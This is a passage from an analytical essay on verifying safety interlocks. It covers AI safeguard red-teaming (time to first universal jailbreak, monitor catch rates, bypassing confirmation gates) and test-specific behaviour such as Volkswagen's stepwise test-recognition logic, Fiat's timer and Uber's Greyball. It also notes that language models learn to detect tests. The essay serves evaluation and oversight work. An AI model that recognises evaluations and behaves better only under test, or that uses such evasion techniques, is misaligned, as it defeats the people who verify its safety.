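The design choices carry over well to AI services, and they show which tests are adversarial. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model followed its rules for teenagers better than its predecessor did on difficult examples, including adversarial ones. But OpenAI ran these tests with the under-18 protections already switched on, so they show only how the service treats someone it has classified as a minor. They don't test whether a teenager who wants the adult version can get classified as an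 adult. To test that, a verifier would need accounts with realistic histories, because the age estimate relies on them. The verifier would also have to check whether the person using an account is the one who passed the selfie check.

A permission gate makes an AI agent ask the user before it does something consequential, such as paying a bill. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations. OpenAI doesn't describe an attacker in these tests, so the scores measure ordinary reliability.

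The most important attacker may be the company deploying the product, because every confirmation request slows down its customers. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models set their own confirmation policy alongside a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions. A company is allowed to relax its own policy, so an adversarial tester would act as a company that wants no interruptions and check whether the platform-wide confirmations still appear.

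Classifiers that block dangerous requests have had by far the most adversarial testing. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology requests that trip the classifiers go to a less capable model, while OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 blocks the answer. On a fixed set of deliberately hard cases, OpenAI's monitor caught 94.8% of the biological ones and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. For an attacker who can rephrase a request many times, the 80.6% rate matters less than how long it takes to find a request the monitor misses.

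Some interlocks open for users who have verified their identity. OpenAI, for example, gives verified security researchers and life scientists help that it blocks for others. Testers of these interlocks have to model verified users as well as outsiders, because verified users can also misuse their access.

### Time to first success

The usual measure for such attacks is the time an expert needs to find the first one that works. Averaging only the successful attempts understates this time if some testers never succeed. Suppose ten testers get 20 hours each. Six break the system, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 hours, and four run out of time. The six successes average 5.3 hours, but this leaves out the testers for whom the system was hardest. If the other four had succeeded the moment their time ran out, the average would be 11.2 hours, so the true average is higher.

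*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, treats tests that end before any attack works the way medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive when a trial ends. It plots the probability that no attack has worked after a given number of attempts. The probability that at least one has worked is the discovery curve, and the area under that curve up to the attempt budget summarises the result in one number. Two systems that are both breached within 20 attempts can have very different areas if one is breached on the second attempt and the other on the nineteenth. OpenAI similarly reports how GPT-6 Astra holds up as the attacker's budget grows, and for a budget of n attempts counts the defence as successful only if all n fail.

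The best-known result comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. The institute's testers searched each system for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many prohibited requests, in this case about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new method. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

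The factor of about 40 is not decisive, because it rests on one search per system. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and successes arrived at random at a constant rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. The better evidence of improvement is that the published trick was enough to break the first system, while the second required a new one. The measure also depends heavily on what is already public, since the ten minutes exclude the time somebody else spent discovering the weakness.

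UK AISI also warns against generalising. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the time this took varied widely between companies and kinds of request, and between closed models and those with publicly downloadable weights. More capable models were hardly any more robust. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

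FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a jailbreak instead of the hours. Its search found a first universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending $14,200, so the cost for those models is above that amount. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it uses only documented techniques that other developers already defend against.

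The newest models have resisted attacks for longer in some tests. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked each attempt.

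### What a failed search proves

Sceptics object that when testers fail to break something, this proves only the limits of the testers, and the testing of GPT-5.6 supports them. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cybersecurity. Yet UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had fixed those specific jailbreaks before launch and FAR.AI published its results afterwards. But UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The results most likely differ because UK AISI's experts could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and the exact wording of its policies, while FAR.AI's search was designed to be basic.

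A failed search still supports a limited claim, provided the testers state their budget and the attacker they stood in for. FAR.AI's result shows that someone with public techniques and $14,000 would probably have failed against GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That doesn't show the model is secure, but it is useful to know about a model that millions of people can reach. The rule of three from the zero-success bound also works for hours. If successes arrive at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one make it unlikely that similar testers would succeed more often than once in about 330 hours.

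I find the reply convincing for an attacker who works alone and keeps the result private.

The claim is weaker for attacks that spread. If 20,000 owners of a car model each spend 15 minutes trying to fool their cameras, they spend 5,000 hours in total. Most will try the same things, but they have more kinds of objects, cars and light than any laboratory, and they can all copy a success posted online. An 80-hour test by two experts is a good stand-in for one determined driver, but not for all the drivers together. The claim is therefore more useful when the maker can repair a weakness within days, as an AI company can with a hosted service, than when cars stay on old software for months.

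The claim also weakens over time as attackers get better tools. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of its search, and notes that newer automated attackers test more effectively with the same amount of computing. A budget in hours or dollars therefore needs a date and a description of the tools.

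A report on a camera interlock might then read: "In March, two testers with experience of face-recognition attacks spent 80 hours on three cars with current software. They could see the camera's attention score. Using objects that cost less than $100, they tried to keep the assistance running for two minutes while the driver read a book. None of their 210 attempts succeeded, and the longest lasted 40 seconds." A fleet manager can compare the testers' experience, time and budget with those of her drivers. She can also see what the testers left out, such as altered software and more expensive objects. She still has to assume that the car did not recognise the test and behave better because of it.

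## Products that behave differently under test

A car that could recognise a test and behave safely only then would pass every test described so far, however hard the testers tried to fool it. Over at least six years, Volkswagen sold a dozen diesel models whose engine software detected when an emissions test might be under way and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time.

Behaviour is test-specific if the test conditions cause it, which can happen in several ways. One is deliberate recognition, where the maker designs the product to detect a test and change its behaviour. For example, a driver-monitoring system could become stricter whenever satellite navigation places the car on a known test track.

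A maker can also tune a product to a known test without building in a way to detect that test. The product then follows the same rules everywhere, but those rules work well mainly on what the test covers. For example, a maker could train a camera classifier on the cheesecloth used in IIHS tests.

A product may also change mode for a sound technical reason, and the test may happen to cover only one mode. Suppose a cabin camera switches to infrared lighting after dark and tracks eyes less well in that mode. IIHS tests in daylight, so a good result would not cover night driving, even though nobody intended that gap.

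These causes can produce identical test reports, but they have different effects when the test changes. If IIHS began testing at night, the camera would still switch on its infrared lights at dusk. A maker who relied on recognition would have to update the software to recognize the new test, and a maker who relied on tuning would have to retrain the classifier.

Some real cases are hard to classify as deliberate gaming. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes how General Motors enriched the fuel mixture in some Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 whenever the air conditioning was on. This stopped the engine from stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off, so they never measured the excess. Although GM was solving a real engineering problem, it had to pay an $11 million fine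 and recall the cars.

### How Volkswagen's engines recognised a test

An emissions laboratory puts a car on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a speed profile that the regulator publishes so that any laboratory can repeat the test. The main American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles.

Contag and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the engine software and from technical documents that circulated among car tuners. The part that recognised tests set a flag, which the documents call the "acoustic condition". It worked like this:

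1. When the engine starts, the software reads the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. If all are within set limits, it sets the flag to "test". In one version the temperatures could be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C and the pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, so almost any start below about 2,000 metres qualified.
2. Once the car is moving, the software tracks the time since it first exceeded a low speed, and the distance it has covered.
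3. It compares these figures with stored pairs of curves. Each pair gives the smallest and largest distance that fits a particular test profile at each moment. If the car's distance falls outside these limits, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the trip.
4. When it has ruled out every profile, it sets the flag to "normal driving", and the engine changes its settings.

The software could also end the test mode after a set time or number of engine revolutions. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the software stores two profiles, and a commuter sets off for work.

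| Time since moving off | City test allows | Motorway test allows | Commuter has covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.4–1.2 km | 1.5–3.0 km | 0.9 km | Motorway test ruled out |
| 5 minutes | 1.4–2.6 km | 5.5–8.0 km | 3.1 km | City test ruled out, normal driving begins |

The software starts by assuming a test because mistaking a test for a commute could expose the whole scheme, while mistaking a commute for a test only means a few minutes of clean driving. The detector can therefore be crude and still work, as long as it never mistakes a test for ordinary driving.

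The flag then selected between two sets of engine settings, which differed in how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated, among other things. Recirculating exhaust gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the company had to guarantee it for 120,000. Reducing recirculation in normal driving protected the filter, but some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Contag and colleagues found the recognition logic in 406 versions of the software and confirmed that it changed the recirculation settings in at least 247 of them.

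Volkswagen kept updating the detector. The curves first appeared in 2007, when the software checked five profiles, and by 2009 it checked seven. In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, some versions for the Passat also began to check the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer. These versions checked for far more official tests than the others, so more ordinary trips would have looked like a test. The steering check helped to rule those trips out.

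Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, wrote the code, and that Volkswagen switched it on by choosing the settings. A verifier who inspects only the carmaker's own code could therefore miss such a device.

### Fiat's timer

The diesel Fiat 500X used little more than a timer to change its emissions control. Its catalyst stores nitrogen oxides and has to be purged every few minutes, which uses extra fuel. The software had two sets of rules for starting a purge, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". It used the homologation rules until the engine had run for 1,600 seconds or burned 1.3 litres of fuel, whichever came first, and purged less often after that. The European test of the time took about 20 minutes, so it ended before the change. The American test would have lasted long enough to include it, but Fiat sold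 the car in Europe.

In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run the emission controls only in the laboratory. The part about detection may be literally true, because a timer set to last longer than a test detects nothing about the test itself. Contag and colleagues call this passive detection. They count over-inflating the tyres for a dynamometer test as another passive method, which needs no software.

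### When the company knows who is testing

A company can make its software behave differently under test by identifying the tester rather than the test. In December 2014, the ride-hailing company Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits. It used a tool called Greyball, which used app data to identify public officials and limit their service. One enforcement officer booked four rides outside a concert hall within half an hour, and the driver cancelled every time.

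The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and had denied 29 ride requests by enforcement officers in two weeks. Uber's Greyball tool could also show that no cars were available (Fortune, 2017). After the New York Times exposed Greyball in March 2017, Uber said it would stop using the tool against regulators.

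The city then wanted to know whether the deception had continued after Uber received its permit in April 2015. Its officers had inspected some drivers by hailing them through the app and others by walking up to cars waiting at the airport, where the app could not choose the driver. If Uber had been sending officers its best drivers, the hailed drivers would have done better, but both groups failed the same checks at similar rates. This is good evidence against that trick, though the bureau conceded that it is hard to prove a negative.

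An AI company could treat testers the same way, because every user of its service needs an account. It could apply stricter filters to accounts linked to a regulator without changing the model. Even when a company is honest, the version tested may differ from the product. UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, so its results apply to the public service only to the extent that OpenAI released what the institute tested.

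*Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) cites reports of smartphones that ran at a higher clock speed when their software detected a benchmark, a standard speed test, than they did otherwise. Buyers who compared these phones by benchmark score were comparing speeds that the phones did not reach in daily use.

### Testing something other than the product

A maker can also cheat by submitting a specially prepared product for testing. In December 2023, a panel commissioned by the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, reported 174 irregularities in Daihatsu's certification tests, affecting 64 models. Fortune (2023) reported that the irregularities dated back to 1989 and became more frequent from 2014. In some airbag tests, Daihatsu used a different control unit from the one in the cars it sold, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities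 by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

Toyota later admitted irregularities of its own. It had applied for certification of the Crown and the Isis with data from crash tests in which its engineers fired the airbags with a timer. Like an interlock, an airbag system has a sensor that registers a crash, a rule for deciding whether to fire, and an action, which is the inflation. Using a timer tests only the inflation. This is reasonable during development, when an engineer wants to know how well the bag cushions a head if it fires at a given moment, but as evidence for approval it doesn't show whether the car would have detected the crash.

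The equivalent test for a driver-monitoring camera would be to send the "driver is distracted" signal by hand and record that the car sounds its alarm. This would show that the alarm works, but not whether the camera can detect a distracted driver.

Inspecting the cars on the road would not have revealed any of this, because they contained neither the timer nor the special control unit. According to Toyota, the irregularities occurred where the company ran the tests itself or submitted development data, and not where an outside examiner watched. A rigged test leaves it unknown whether a product is safe. When engineers checked the Daihatsu cars again, most met the standards. The exception was one model, sold as the Daihatsu Cast and the Toyota Pixis Joy, whose doors might not unlock after a side collision as the law requires.

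### What the law counts as a defeat device

Emissions law addresses test-specific behaviour based on how the pollution controls perform on the road. For cars, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* define a defeat device much as the American rules for heavy-duty engines do, as a design element that makes the controls less effective in normal use. The element must sense temperature, speed or some other parameter in order to change how the controls work. Software, calibrations and the results of systems interacting all count as design elements.

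Article 3(10) of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) uses nearly the same words, and Article 5(2) bans defeat devices with some exceptions. The table compares these exceptions with the American ones.

| Exception | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The official tests substantially include the conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against damage or accident | Yes, for the vehicle | Yes, for the engine, if safe operation of the vehicle also requires it |
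| The device does no more than starting the engine requires | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency vehicles | Yes, under certain conditions | No |

The exception for conditions included in the tests is there because the laboratory then measures the extra pollution, so the result misleads nobody.

Neither definition requires that the maker meant to cheat or that the device recognises a test. In both, the phrase "for the purpose of" refers to changing the emission controls, which ordinary engine software does all the time. A detector like Volkswagen's, a timer like Fiat's and a mode change that merely coincides with the test can all be defeat devices if they weaken the controls in normal use and no exception applies. If EPA investigates a suspicious design, a separate US federal regulation requires the maker to show that the design doesn't unnecessarily reduce the effectiveness of the controls.

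Leaving intent out is sensible because it is hard to establish. Barthe and colleagues first describe software as "doped" if its maker has intentionally hidden a function in it that works against the user or society, and then set intent aside. They give the example of an update that disabled iPhones after unauthorised repairs. It looked deliberate but was caused by a software glitch, and the phones would have behaved the same way if Apple had intended it.

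A rule that ignores intent depends heavily on its exceptions. European carmakers did not hide their devices but claimed that the exception for engine protection covered them. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan.

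In December 2020, the EU Court of Justice made that claim much harder to sustain. The case concerned a carmaker accused of installing software that distorted approval tests, and it was the first time the Court had interpreted the term "defeat device", according to an opinion in later proceedings (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021). The Court ruled that preventing the "ageing or clogging up" of an engine does not justify such a device, as Bloomberg's *Volkswagen Loses EU Top Court Ruling in Diesel Scandal* (2020) reports. To be justified, the device must protect against "sudden and exceptional damage", and the risk must be immediate and create a specific hazard while someone is driving.

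The ruling also broadened the definition of a defeat device to include software that improves emission control during approval tests, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs in normal use, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021). Otherwise a maker could have defended a car like Volkswagen's by pointing out that it also ran cleanly at the start of many ordinary trips, before the software had ruled out a test.

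In July 2022, the Court considered whether the exception covered cars that recirculated exhaust gas fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C. European laboratories tested within that range, but much of the European year is colder. The Court held that the exception cannot cover a device that has to operate for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

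The same approach would suit interlocks. A rule for driver monitoring could ban any design element that makes the monitoring less effective in ordinary driving than under test, unless the test covers those conditions or a specific hazard requires it. A regulator could then act on the difference without having to find the engineer who ordered it.

### Does a pass prove anything?

Volkswagen's example suggests a general argument against relying on tests:

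1. A product can compute a signal that separates test conditions from ordinary use.
2. Its behaviour may depend on that signal.
3. So a pass shows nothing about how the product behaves outside test conditions.

*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a toy engine controller. The throttle runs from 0 to 2, but the official test uses only values up to 1. An honest controller always emits half the throttle value in nitrogen oxides. A cheating one does the same up to 1, but above that it emits half the square of the throttle value. At full throttle, the honest controller emits 1 unit and the cheating one 2. No number of measurements within the test range could tell them apart.

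A verifier could design tests to look like ordinary use so that products find them harder to recognize. This works only partly, because a cheating product doesn't have to identify tests accurately. If an official test resembles one ordinary trip in ten, the product can behave well on that one and badly on the other nine. To remove the advantage altogether, the tests would have to cover the whole range of ordinary trips.

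Driver-monitoring tests differ from ordinary driving in ways that software could detect. IIHS restarts the car between attempts, which few commuters do. Euro NCAP varies where the driver looks, but each spot check follows the same timing, which software could recognise.

The second step is only that behaviour may depend on the signal, and most makers have good reasons not to let it. Cheating risks fines and recalls, and an engineer might report it. But the diesel results show that large differences between test and road can be common in an industry, whether or not each maker planned them. Training can produce the same dependence, for instance if a carmaker trains its camera mostly on staged recordings that resemble the official test. Language models have learned to detect tests though nobody programmed them to.

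The conclusion is too strong, because a pass at least shows that the product can behave safely. Volkswagen's pollution controls worked when the software enabled them, whereas a car that fails in the laboratory may lack the necessary hardware. A pass is also evidence about ordinary use if most makers are honest, but cheating limits how strong that evidence can be.

As a made-up example, suppose 63% of products are safe in use and always pass the test. Another 27% are unsafe and behave the same under test as in use, but pass by luck one time in five. The remaining 10% are unsafe in use but always pass because they detect the test.

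| Independent tests passed in a row | Probability that the product is safe in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 100 | 86% |

The verifier learns a lot from the first pass, because it rules out most of the unsafe products that don't cheat. Passes after the third add almost nothing, since nearly all the remaining doubt is about products that would pass every time. If only 1% of products cheated and the same proportion of honest ones were safe, the limit on the verifier's confidence would be about 99% instead of 86%. To get past that limit, the verifier needs evidence about cheating itself.

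## Finding test-specific behaviour from outside and in the code

American regulators missed Volkswagen's cheating for years because they tested passenger cars only in the laboratory. A university team found the evidence by driving the cars on public roads with an exhaust analyser on board.

### Three diesels in California

Researchers at the European Commission had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted four to seven times the nitrogen oxide limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that advises governments, wanted similar measurements for diesels sold in the United States, where the limit was stricter. It hired West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

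For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues rented two cars and got a third from a private owner, so the makers had no chance to prepare them. They drove the cars on up to five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. California's regulator also ran two of the cars through the official cycle in its own laboratory. The limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

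| Car | Nitrogen oxide control | On the road | Official cycle in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2.0 litres | Storage catalyst | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B, same engine | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C, 3.0 litres | Urea injection | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

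The team ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. On the official cycle, the portable analyser agreed with the laboratory's instruments to within a fifth, a difference too small to explain a factor of 15. The engines were warm at the start of every road trip, which should have lowered emissions, because a diesel emits most of its nitrogen oxides in the first minutes after a cold start. Car A still emitted about 15 times the limit or more on a drive through central Los Angeles that followed, with small changes, the streets on which engineers had originally based the official American cycle.

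Car B also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres, to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches with the cruise control on, it met the limit, so its pollution controls could work outside a laboratory.

Car C shows that a diesel could meet the American limit in ordinary city traffic. Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B might have a different control strategy, a different or undersized catalyst, or a setting that saved urea so that the owner had to refill it less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that results from three cars might not apply to other diesels. Their report concealed the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

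The road tests showed a discrepancy but did not explain it. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that regulators confronted Volkswagen with the findings in May 2014. The company recalled cars late that year, but EPA said the recall barely helped. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after EPA and California had refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale. A verifier that has only outside measurements may therefore need the power to block sales to get an explanation from the maker.

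### Varied tests and road tests

The EPA had been testing heavy lorries on the road, but not cars. Its head of transport told reporters that the agency had the equipment and had chosen to use it where most of the emissions were. CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on* reports that Volkswagen's software would have failed the test the EPA used for heavy-duty engines.

On 25 September 2015, EPA (2015) wrote to carmakers that it might test any vehicle for defeat devices using "driving cycles and conditions that may reasonably be expected" in normal use. EPA relied on an existing regulation, so it could have done this earlier. It didn't specify the extra cycles, so makers can't tune cars to them in advance. It also told makers to expect longer testing and to supply production vehicles on request.

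The extra tests soon led to the discovery of at least eight undisclosed software functions in Fiat Chrysler diesels, according to EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*. About 100,000 Ram pickups and Jeep Grand Cherokees from model years 2014 to 2016 had such functions, and EPA alleged that some of the functions were defeat devices. Many of them did not operate during certification tests, according to DieselNet, so repeating the official cycle would not have revealed them.

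According to Thompson and colleagues, European regulators considered making tests less predictable by randomly generating laboratory cycles or by testing on the road with portable analysers. A random laboratory cycle gives precise measurements and defeats software that compares the drive with stored speed profiles. But the car is still on rollers, so software could detect the test by checking whether the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. A road test removes that clue, but traffic, hills and weather make the measurements noisier.

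The EU added a road test, the real-driving emissions test, to its laboratory cycle. ICCT (2014) had by then collected measurements from 97 road trips in 15 diesel cars, mostly supplied by members of the group preparing the rules. Road measurements are noisier, so the road limit is looser. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) give the laboratory limit as 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and the road limit as 168 for cars admitted up to 2020 and 120 for later ones, which is 2.1 and 1.5 times the laboratory limit. A road trip must also meet conditions on speed and acceleration to count as a valid test, so carmakers still know roughly what kind of driving a test will involve.

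### Robust cleanness

Emissions on the road will always differ somewhat from those in the laboratory, so a verifier has to decide how much difference is too much. Robust cleanness answers this by requiring that inputs close to the official test give outputs close to those of the official test. D'Argenio and colleagues proposed the definition, which depends on five things that the verifier fixes in advance:

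- the standard inputs, such as the speed profile of the official cycle;
- an input distance, d_in, which measures how far another drive is from the standard one;
- an input threshold, κi, beyond which the comparison no longer applies;
- an output distance, d_out, such as the difference in nitrogen oxides per kilometre;
- an output threshold, κo, the largest difference in output that is acceptable.

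Write P(i) for the output that product P gives for input i. If the product always responds to the same input in the same way, it is robustly clean when, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

if d_in(i, i′) ≤ κi, then d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κo.

Over a 20-minute drive, the condition applies at each moment until the two drives differ by more than κi. If the product can respond to the same input in several ways, each possible output for one drive must be within κo of some possible output for the other.

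The toy engine controllers described earlier illustrate the definition. The official test stops at a throttle value of 1, and full throttle is 2. The honest controller always emits half the throttle value, while the cheating one emits half the square of that value between 1 and 2. With κi = 2 and κo = 1, the honest controller is robustly clean because all its outputs lie between 0 and 1. The cheating controller fails because it emits 2 at full throttle and almost nothing at the lowest setting in the test.

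The thresholds can also hide cheating. With κi = 0.1, the comparison stops at a throttle value of 1.1, where the cheating controller emits 0.605, compared with 0.5 at a value of 1. That difference of about 0.1 is far below a κo of 1. A maker who could set the thresholds for its own product would want a small κi and a large κo. But if a product fails even with a large κo, the result is hard to dispute.

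### The Nissan experiment

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the definition to a Nissan NV200 Evalia, a diesel people carrier. Their standard input was the European laboratory cycle of the time, an 11-kilometre drive lasting 1,180 seconds. The input distance was the difference in speed at each second, with κi = 15 km/h. The output was the nitrogen oxides emitted per kilometre over the whole drive, with κo = 180 mg/km.

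They put the car on a dynamometer, and a person drove the official cycle and then variations of it. One variation raised the acceleration at four points from 0.94 to 1.5 metres per second squared. Another added a small sine wave to the target speed:

v(t) = official speed at second t + 5 · sin(0.5t), or 0 if the result is negative.

This makes the speed drift up and down by 5 km/h about every 13 seconds, as it might for a driver who doesn't hold the pedal steady.

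| | Official cycle | Harder acceleration | Sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in speed, as driven | | Under 15 km/h | Under 14 km/h |
| Nitrogen oxides, mg/km | 180 | 204 | 584 |
| Difference from the official cycle | | 24 | 404 |
| Carbon dioxide, g/km | 189 | 186 | 182 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Both variations stayed within κi, so the definition allowed up to 360 milligrams. Harder acceleration raised emissions only slightly, while the sine wave more than tripled them. Carbon dioxide, which roughly tracks fuel use, was slightly lower on the sine wave, so the engine wasn't simply working harder.

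The official cycle is unusually smooth. Thompson and colleagues compared drives by relative positive acceleration, which measures how much a car speeds up over a given distance. The European cycle had a value of 0.15 metres per second squared, while their California routes had values between 0.24 and 0.33. Adding a wobble makes the cycle more like real traffic.

### What a failure shows, and what a pass leaves open

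The Nissan's emissions depended heavily on a small change in driving, but this doesn't show that anyone planned it. The car controlled nitrogen oxides by recirculating exhaust gas through a valve, which can reduce performance. An engineer might close the valve whenever the driver accelerates so that the engine responds well, and the sine-wave test involves repeated acceleration. Software written to recognise the official cycle could produce the same figures. A verifier would need more test variations or the code to tell the two explanations apart. A regulator may not need to, because emissions law doesn't require intent.

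The absolute figures are also doubtful. The car emitted 180 milligrams on the official cycle, more than twice the limit for its class, which Biewer and colleagues attribute to a lack of calibration and of the optimisations a maker would apply. Comparing drives on the same equipment is more reliable, though the published figures include no repeat runs to show how much the result varies when nothing is changed.

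A finite series of tests can refute robust cleanness but can't prove it. There are infinitely many drives within 15 km/h of the official cycle, and a verifier tries only a handful. If the product's behaviour varies from run to run, each test also shows only one of the outputs the product could have produced, while part of the definition concerns all of them.

Whether a variation exposes a cheat also depends on what the cheat measures. Volkswagen's software compared the distance covered with stored curves. In the invented example, a city test allowed between 1.4 and 2.6 km after five minutes. Driving 10 km/h faster throughout would have increased a car's distance from 2.0 km to about 2.8 km, and the software would have switched to normal driving. The sine wave would probably have left the software in test mode, because the shortfall on each downswing nearly cancels the extra distance on the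 upswing. The Nissan travelled only 142 metres further on the sine wave than on the official cycle.

Neither variation would have exposed Fiat's timer, which changed the settings after 1,600 seconds, because both ended after 1,180 seconds. The verifier would have to lengthen the drive to catch a timer, for example by running the cycle twice and treating the repetition as part of the standard input.

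### Letting a computer look for the failing drive

Biewer and colleagues chose the sine wave by hand. Their 2023 paper automates the choice with falsification, in which a program searches for an input that breaks a stated rule. The search needs a measure of how close each drive comes to breaking the rule. The paper uses κo minus the difference between the drive's emissions and those of the official cycle, which is negative when the drive breaks the rule.

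The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a drive within κi of the official cycle.
2. Change it slightly and work out the new value.
3. If the value has fallen, continue from the new drive.
4. If it has risen, usually go back to the old drive, but sometimes continue from the new one anyway. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a drive that is only slightly bad.
5. Stop when the value falls below zero or after 3,000 attempts.

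On a real car, 3,000 drives of 20 minutes would take 41 days without a break, so the verifier needs a model of the car that predicts emissions almost instantly. Biewer and colleagues built theirs from ordinary trips in two Audi A6 diesels, one admitted in 2020 and one in 2021, using a phone app that reads the car's diagnostic port once a second. The model predicts emissions at a given speed and acceleration by averaging the car's recorded emissions at similar values.

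For the 2020 car, the model predicted 86 milligrams per kilometre on the official cycle. With κo = 88, the search found a nearby drive with a predicted 182, which breaks the rule by 8. For the 2021 car, the model predicted 9 on the official cycle, and 100 separate searches found no prediction above 11. The researchers left driving these cycles in the real cars for future work, so the result for the 2020 car is promising but unconfirmed. They plan to test the predicted failure on the car and, if the prediction is wrong, add the new data to the model and search again.

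The model contains only speed and acceleration, so it can't reveal a dependence on the steering wheel, the outside temperature or the time since the engine started. It also treats accelerations up to 2 metres per second squared apart as similar. That margin is larger than the harder acceleration used on the Nissan, so the model may blur the effect of how hard the driver accelerates.

The method would also miss the kind of cheating that Volkswagen practised. Because all the data come from the road, a car that recognises the laboratory would be in its dirty mode in every recording. The model would therefore predict high emissions for both the official cycle and similar cycles, and the search would find no difference. To catch such a car, the verifier should compare the predictions with a measured laboratory result instead of a predicted one.

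### Why random tests beat a fixed one

A verifier with no model or suspicion to guide a search can still choose test conditions at random, which gives a guarantee that a fixed test can't. Suppose a product misbehaves in a share s of the conditions it will meet in use, and the verifier draws k of those conditions at random. The chance that every draw misses the bad conditions is (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of catching the product is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

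| Share of conditions with bad behaviour | 3 draws | 10 draws | 30 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A fixed set of tests that the product already passes cannot reveal test-specific behaviour, however many conditions the set contains or however often the verifier repeats it.

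Random testing doesn't rule out cheating, since a maker can respond by having its product misbehave less often. If the maker wants at least an even chance of passing tests in 30 randomly drawn conditions, the product can misbehave in at most 2.3% of conditions. But the maker then gains much less from cheating. For example, a driver-monitoring system that is lenient on only one trip in 50 would do little to please customers who want fewer warnings.

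The calculation assumes that the maker can't change the product after learning which conditions the verifier has drawn. The verifier must also draw from the conditions of real use. Euro NCAP picks its accessories and glance locations at random, but from a published list, so a product could behave well on the list and badly elsewhere. The tests also must not share a feature that lets the product recognise them. If 100 random cycles all take place on rollers and the software checks for a motionless steering wheel, the verifier has in effect drawn the same condition 100 times.

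### Small changes for a driver-monitoring camera

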